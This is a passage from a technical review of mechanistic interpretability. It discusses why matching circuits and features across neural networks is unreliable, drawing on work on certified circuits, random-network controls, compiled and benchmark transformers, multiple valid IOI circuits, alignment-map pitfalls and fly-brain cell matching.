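One remedy is to repeat the search and keep only the components it selects consistently. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search 1,000 times, each time after deleting examples at random from the dataset. They include a component in the circuit only if almost all the runs select it. They exclude the rest, including those that are undecided because the runs were neither almost all for selecting them nor almost all for leaving them out.

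This gives a mathematical guarantee. For image networks, Anani and colleagues usually delete each image with probability 0.6 and require 95% agreement. Suppose someone replaces one image in the dataset. A given image appears in only 40% of the runs, so even if all of those runs changed their vote, 55% would still support the original decision. With two replaced images, 64% of the runs could change and the guarantee would fail. In general, it covers up to

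r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

additions, removals or replacements, where τ is the required agreement and p the probability of deletion. Because the runs only estimate the true level of agreement, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

For GPT-2 small, r was between 8 and 59. The largest value required deleting 99% of a set of 100 prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average. The proof guarantees only that a majority of runs would still make the same decision about each certified component. Agreement could still fall below τ, which would leave the component undecided. The guarantee also doesn't cover a change of search method or settings.

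Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds for 100 classes of image. The circuits' overlap averaged 0.973 and stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. This isn't comparable with the 0.56 above, because every repetition used the same images and already combined 1,000 searches. In a harder test, they searched again using different collections of images. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, but both varied widely on a collection of objects from outside the network's training categories.

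Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is faithful. The certified circuits classified 95% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile images.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Even a reliable difference between two circuits may not reflect a difference in how the network works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model receives five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should produce the target next. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

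They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they drew words from four frequency bands and a mixed set, and searched for a circuit three times per condition, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tries removing edges one at a time and discards those whose removal barely affects the output.

| Model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions |
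|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The gaps are small but statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency affects which edges the search selects. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that these models have a special mechanism for copying rare words.

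Bayat Makou and colleagues found no good evidence of a real difference between the circuits from five conditions. They started with the core of edges that appeared in all five, then added the edges that appeared in only one. These extra edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in their own, while adding the same number of random edges had little effect. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits.

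The circuits' accuracy depended partly on which words were used to find them. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while those found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

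The core contained the heads that the induction explanation predicts. The odds of being in the core were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads. Induction heads were overrepresented in the core of the three largest models. The core included seven of the eight induction heads in Pythia-410M and all of those in Pythia-1B.

These tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests also found differences in both edges and performance.

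When researchers run a circuit on its own, they often keep all the outgoing connections from its components, including those that the search rejected. This raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to work under new conditions because of connections that aren't part of it.

The same approach could work for two networks, A and B. Researchers could find the edges in B that correspond to those in A's circuit and run B with only those edges. If B performed as well with these edges as with its own circuit, the difference between the two lists of edges would be poor evidence that the networks use different mechanisms.

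### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Similar circuits can be misleading too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science exam questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% for at least half of a task's prompts. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and another search method found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

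The shared components matter to the model, but they aren't specific to a task. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other search method, the difference was 5.4 points.

Much of the overlap between circuits comes from blocks of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, and 14 of these were neuron blocks. These blocks make up about 4% of the model's components but up to 41% of a circuit. Each block contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but rely on different neurons in it.

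Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's. But the selected neurons varied much more from prompt to prompt. For a typical task, only 3.9% of the neurons selected for one prompt belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 88.6% for larger components. Using smaller units therefore reduces the false similarity between tasks but makes the search less consistent across prompts.

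Some larger components seem to be specific to one task. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. None of the other five tasks showed such a clear separation.

### Features in random networks

Networks can also appear similar before they have learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Like Gerasimov and colleagues with GPT-2, they found that automated descriptions of features from random networks could accurately predict where the features were active. The scores were often similar to those for trained networks, especially in the larger models. When they replaced each word's representation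 with fresh noise, scores fell almost to chance, so the test doesn't give every SAE a high score.

One possible reason is that each word appears in only a small part of a text, and a random network preserves this pattern. The features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

Two random networks could both have a feature for "Tuesday", and the features would match because they fire on the same word. In the earlier comparison of Pythia and Mamba, most of the near-perfect matches were between single-token features. Matches between features that respond to a theme across many words would be better evidence that the networks learned the same thing.

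Researchers can also randomise part of the SAE and leave the network intact. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed part of each SAE instead of training it. On a test that used five features to detect a concept, these SAEs did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists circuit discovery among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper recommends comparing results with those from a randomised network. It also lists milder alternatives, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained copy, which help show which part of the network or stage of training a result depends on.

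A third option is to choose the circuit at random. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a 16-head network that identifies particle jets from top quarks. They found a circuit of six heads that retained 97.3% of the network's performance, but about 4% of random six-head sets did at least as well, which implies roughly 320 such sets among the 8,008 possible. A search of a second network could easily return a different one of these sets, even if the two networks worked identically.

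### When an overlap of 0.6 means little

Suppose networks A and B have 1,000 components each, and researchers have matched them one to one. A search for the IOI circuit returns 124 components in each network, of which 93 are counterparts. The overlap is 93 / (124 + 124 − 93), or 0.60. The invented figures below show how four controls could change the interpretation:

| Comparison | Shared components | Overlap |
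|---|---|---|
| IOI in A and B, with the matches shuffled | about 15 | 0.07 |
| IOI in A and in a copy of B with random weights | 41 | 0.20 |
| IOI in A and addition in B | 88 | 0.55 |
| **IOI in A and B** | **93** | **0.60** |
| IOI in A, searched twice with different prompts | 106 | 0.75 |

Most of the 0.60 overlap between A's and B's IOI circuits isn't specific to IOI, because B's addition circuit shares almost as many components with A's IOI circuit as B's IOI circuit does. The overlap is still well above the 0.07 for shuffled matches and the 0.20 for the random copy, so neither the circuits' size nor the architecture alone accounts for it.

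Judging by the repeated search, even a network identical to A would probably have an overlap of only about 0.75. The observed overlap is a quarter of the way from the unrelated-task level to that figure. The researchers would need to repeat all these comparisons several times to find out whether a difference of 0.05 is larger than the noise.

Researchers could also remove the general-purpose components before comparing the circuits. If the same 88 components account for the overlap in both cases, each IOI circuit has 36 others, and the two networks share five of these. Chance would produce only one or two, so the five may be a real correspondence. Researchers could then test whether these five do what the IOI explanation predicts, such as copying the unrepeated name.

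## Why is comparison harder to validate in learned networks than in built ones?

When researchers write an algorithm themselves and turn it into a network, they can check an explanation of the network against that algorithm. They can't do this for a trained network, because nobody knows for certain which algorithm it learned. Controls can show that a match between two trained circuits is more than chance or an artifact of the search method, but not that the explanation is right.

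### Networks compiled from programs

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as a block of neurons does, while others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

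The main example in the Tracr paper is a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr turns the first step into a block of neurons and the second into an attention head, and gives each result its own dimension in the residual stream.

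The program then serves as an answer key. If researchers compile two different programs for the same task, they know in advance that a comparison should find a difference. Sun and Toneva calibrated Congruity on hand-coded solutions for this reason.

Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and their features never share directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, and penalised any change in a layer's output. A compressed network that sorts numbers kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each possible place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a single number.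 Even this limited training meant that the known explanation of the compiled network no longer fit the compressed one exactly.

A network trained in the ordinary way may depart further from the program. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs. The programs helped predict how many layers and heads a transformer needs, but the trained transformers' attention patterns resembled those in the programs to varying degrees. The match was only partial for reversing a string, according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024).

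### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, looked for a middle way. They trained transformers with three goals:

1. The network should give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. If researchers replace the activation of a component in the intended circuit with its value on another input, the output should change as it would in the program.
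3. If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output should not change.

An earlier method lacked the third goal, and its networks often used components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues used all three goals to produce 86 networks, including one with a simplified IOI circuit. The weights they compared had a distribution similar to that of an ordinary trained network.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) turned 84 of these circuits into a test of explanations. They used the original programs to label each of the 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. An AI agent received each circuit and had to work out what its components do. The best of four language models chose the right role 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common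 role. The model that described components best averaged 0.59 out of 1 for its descriptions and identified the whole task in 83% of cases.

The agent also studied a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which developed through ordinary training. One model explained eight of its ten components correctly. But this circuit wasn't built from a program, so "correct" can only mean that the explanation agrees with other evidence about the circuit.

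Success on the 84 circuits may not carry over to ordinary networks, because the circuits have fewer than two components on average and each network does only one task. The special training also has side effects. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, which may explain why some gradient-based search methods did badly on them. When they set activations to zero instead of replacing them, components outside the circuits also affected the output, so even these circuits may not fully explain what the networks do.

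The third training goal matters most for comparison because it pushes the network to do the task with one chosen set of components. Ordinary training has no such goal.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network has only one valid explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

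They found 85 circuits in this network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two readings. It has two hidden neurons, and its output is three times the first minus twice the second:

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
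| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The first neuron computes OR if any activation above zero counts as "on", and AND if only an activation of 2 counts. The second neuron is just as ambiguous, so we can call the first OR and the second AND, or the other way round. Either way, the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR.

An intervention can distinguish between these two readings. Suppose we run the network on 0 and 0 but set the first neuron to 2. The output is 6, which counts as 1. This output is correct if the first neuron represents OR, because OR is then on and AND is off. If the first neuron represents AND, the output should have been 0.

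Interventions do not always show which explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network by swapping activations between inputs. Each algorithm passed every test under some alignments with the neurons, and there were 159 such alignments in total.

The totals probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count as two. But this overcounting can't explain why two different algorithms both passed.

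The ambiguity grew quickly with size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, but only up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so their ambiguity is hard to predict. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

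### Two IOI circuits with 4% overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. Their search gives every edge an adjustable switch and trains the switches toward three goals: the chosen edges should do the task with all others set to zero, there should be few of them, and the rest of the model should fail without them. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

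For IOI, the first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both preferred the right name in every test sentence, yet they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Over 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 edges without the penalty.

Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect such alternatives. In their simplified account, each edge adds a small amount to the evidence for one name, and many different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total. For example, contributions of 0.3 and 0.5 have the same effect as a single contribution of 0.8. The number of possible sets is enormous, and a small difference in the total doesn't change which name has the most evidence.

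They also conclude that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, about as good as guessing, although it still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to the second circuit, or that circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

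Their smallest circuit suggests how a circuit could work in isolation without reflecting what the model does. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first block of neurons, then to one attention head, then to the output. On its own, it was right 86.7% of the time. But the head is one of GPT-2 small's copy suppression heads, which lower the right answer's score in the full model.

In the three-edge circuit, nothing directs the head's attention to particular tokens, so it should attend equally to every token so far. It then lowers the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once, which leaves the correct name with the higher score. The small circuit would therefore solve the task by a shortcut that the full model doesn't use.

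Training the switches is itself a way of fitting a solution to the task, so this search especially needs a control on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

Even if only some of these circuits reflect normal operation, researchers who find different circuits in A and B may have found two of the many that both networks contain. If they keep searching B until they find a circuit that resembles A's, they may succeed even if the explanation of A is wrong.

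### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Fitted maps add another source of ambiguity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common test of whether a network runs a proposed algorithm. For IOI, the algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The test works as follows:

1. Train a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable.
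2. Run the network on two sentences, and replace those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second.
3. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether it outputs the name that the algorithm would choose after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network passes this test for any algorithm that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that the network also solves the task, that its activations preserve all the information about the input, and that every output is reachable from some activation. The network then passes because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the activations, computing the algorithm's answer, and choosing activations that produce that answer.

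In practice too, Pythia models with random weights passed the IOI test perfectly when the map was flexible, although they can't do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to older arguments in philosophy that almost any physical system can count as running almost any program. Philosophers had hoped to avoid that conclusion by requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions, but the theorem applies to a test that already requires this.

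Restricting the map restores some of the test's value. With linear maps, the scores for Pythia-410M rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Testing on new names also helps, because flexible maps failed on names that were absent from training. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also make unconnected features look connected. Suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". It stores number separately as n, which is −1 for singular subjects. The model uses a plural verb only if n is positive. A map could use the coordinates u = g and v = n − 2g. For "man", u is −1 and v is 1. If we replace u with its value for "woman", which is 1, and convert back, n becomes v + 2u, or 3. The verb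 becomes plural, so gender appears to control number, but this link comes entirely from the map.

*Parasite Features* reports this effect in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. The same kind of map yielded a "carry the one" feature in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the feature could turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81, the sum without the carry. But removing both coordinates lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Maps could also use the same carry information to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying.

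These checks could also help researchers compare networks. If they move a feature from network A to network B with a fitted map, they can remove the corresponding directions from B and see whether B's normal performance suffers. A small loss does not prove that the directions are unused, because other components may compensate.

### Matching cells in two fly brains

Neuroscientists also compare circuits that nobody designed, but they have evidence that researchers comparing separately trained networks lack. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) compared a wiring diagram of one fruit fly's whole brain with a diagram of part of another fly's brain. For nearly every neuron in the partial diagram, they found a neuron of similar shape in the whole-brain diagram.

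The two flies inherited similar genes and developed in similar ways, which gives researchers a reason to expect their neurons to correspond. Researchers can also group neurons by the stem cells that produced them, and Trott notes that neuroscientists compare cells by gene expression. If several kinds of evidence agree, a match is unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

Matching cell types between brains is still difficult. Schlegel and colleagues couldn't reliably identify about a third of the types that earlier researchers had proposed based on the partial brain. They suggested defining a cell type as a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in another brain than to any other cell in the same brain.

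Matching cells don't need to have the same settings either. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in their connection strengths and the cells' electrical properties. About 2% produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different settings.

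Two networks trained from different seeds did not inherit their components from a shared trained network. If both have an induction head, the heads are like the wings of birds and insects, which do the same job but evolved separately. Their similarity can show that training tends to produce such heads, but there is no shared ancestry to confirm that a particular head in one network corresponds to a particular head in the other.

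Fine-tuned copies of one model do have a common ancestor, and each head in a copy descends from the head with the same number in the original. Researchers could therefore shuffle a copy's heads and check whether a matching method recovers the original order. They could also train two copies of a partly trained model on different data, which would show how well the method works as the copies drift apart. These tests would show only whether the method can match heads that share an origin, not whether those heads play the same role, because a head's role can change during training, as happened with one of Pythia-160M's name movers.

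### Open weights, retraining and equivalence

In other respects, network researchers have much better evidence than neuroscientists do. They can read every weight, record every activation, and run the same input as often as they like. For some models they also have copies saved throughout training, and they can retrain a small model with one setting changed.

Knowing every weight in a network does not guarantee a unique explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues had full access to their XOR network and still found thousands of explanations. Retraining can show what causes a circuit to form, but researchers still have to decide which explanation of each new network is right.

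Another response is to build networks whose explanations are easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) converts small circuits into a form that an automatic solver can handle. The solver either proves that an explanation describes the circuit exactly throughout a stated range of inputs or returns a counterexample. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than testing a sample of prompts, but it applies to narrow claims about small circuits, not to language models in general.

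Demanding a unique explanation may also be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Congruity does not require a unique explanation, because it does not identify the algorithm.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on what researchers want to do. Removing either of the two circuits with 4% overlap reduces GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI to about chance, so researchers who only want to stop the model from doing IOI can use either one. The choice matters if they want to predict which connections GPT-2 medium uses, because the two circuits would lead to different predictions.
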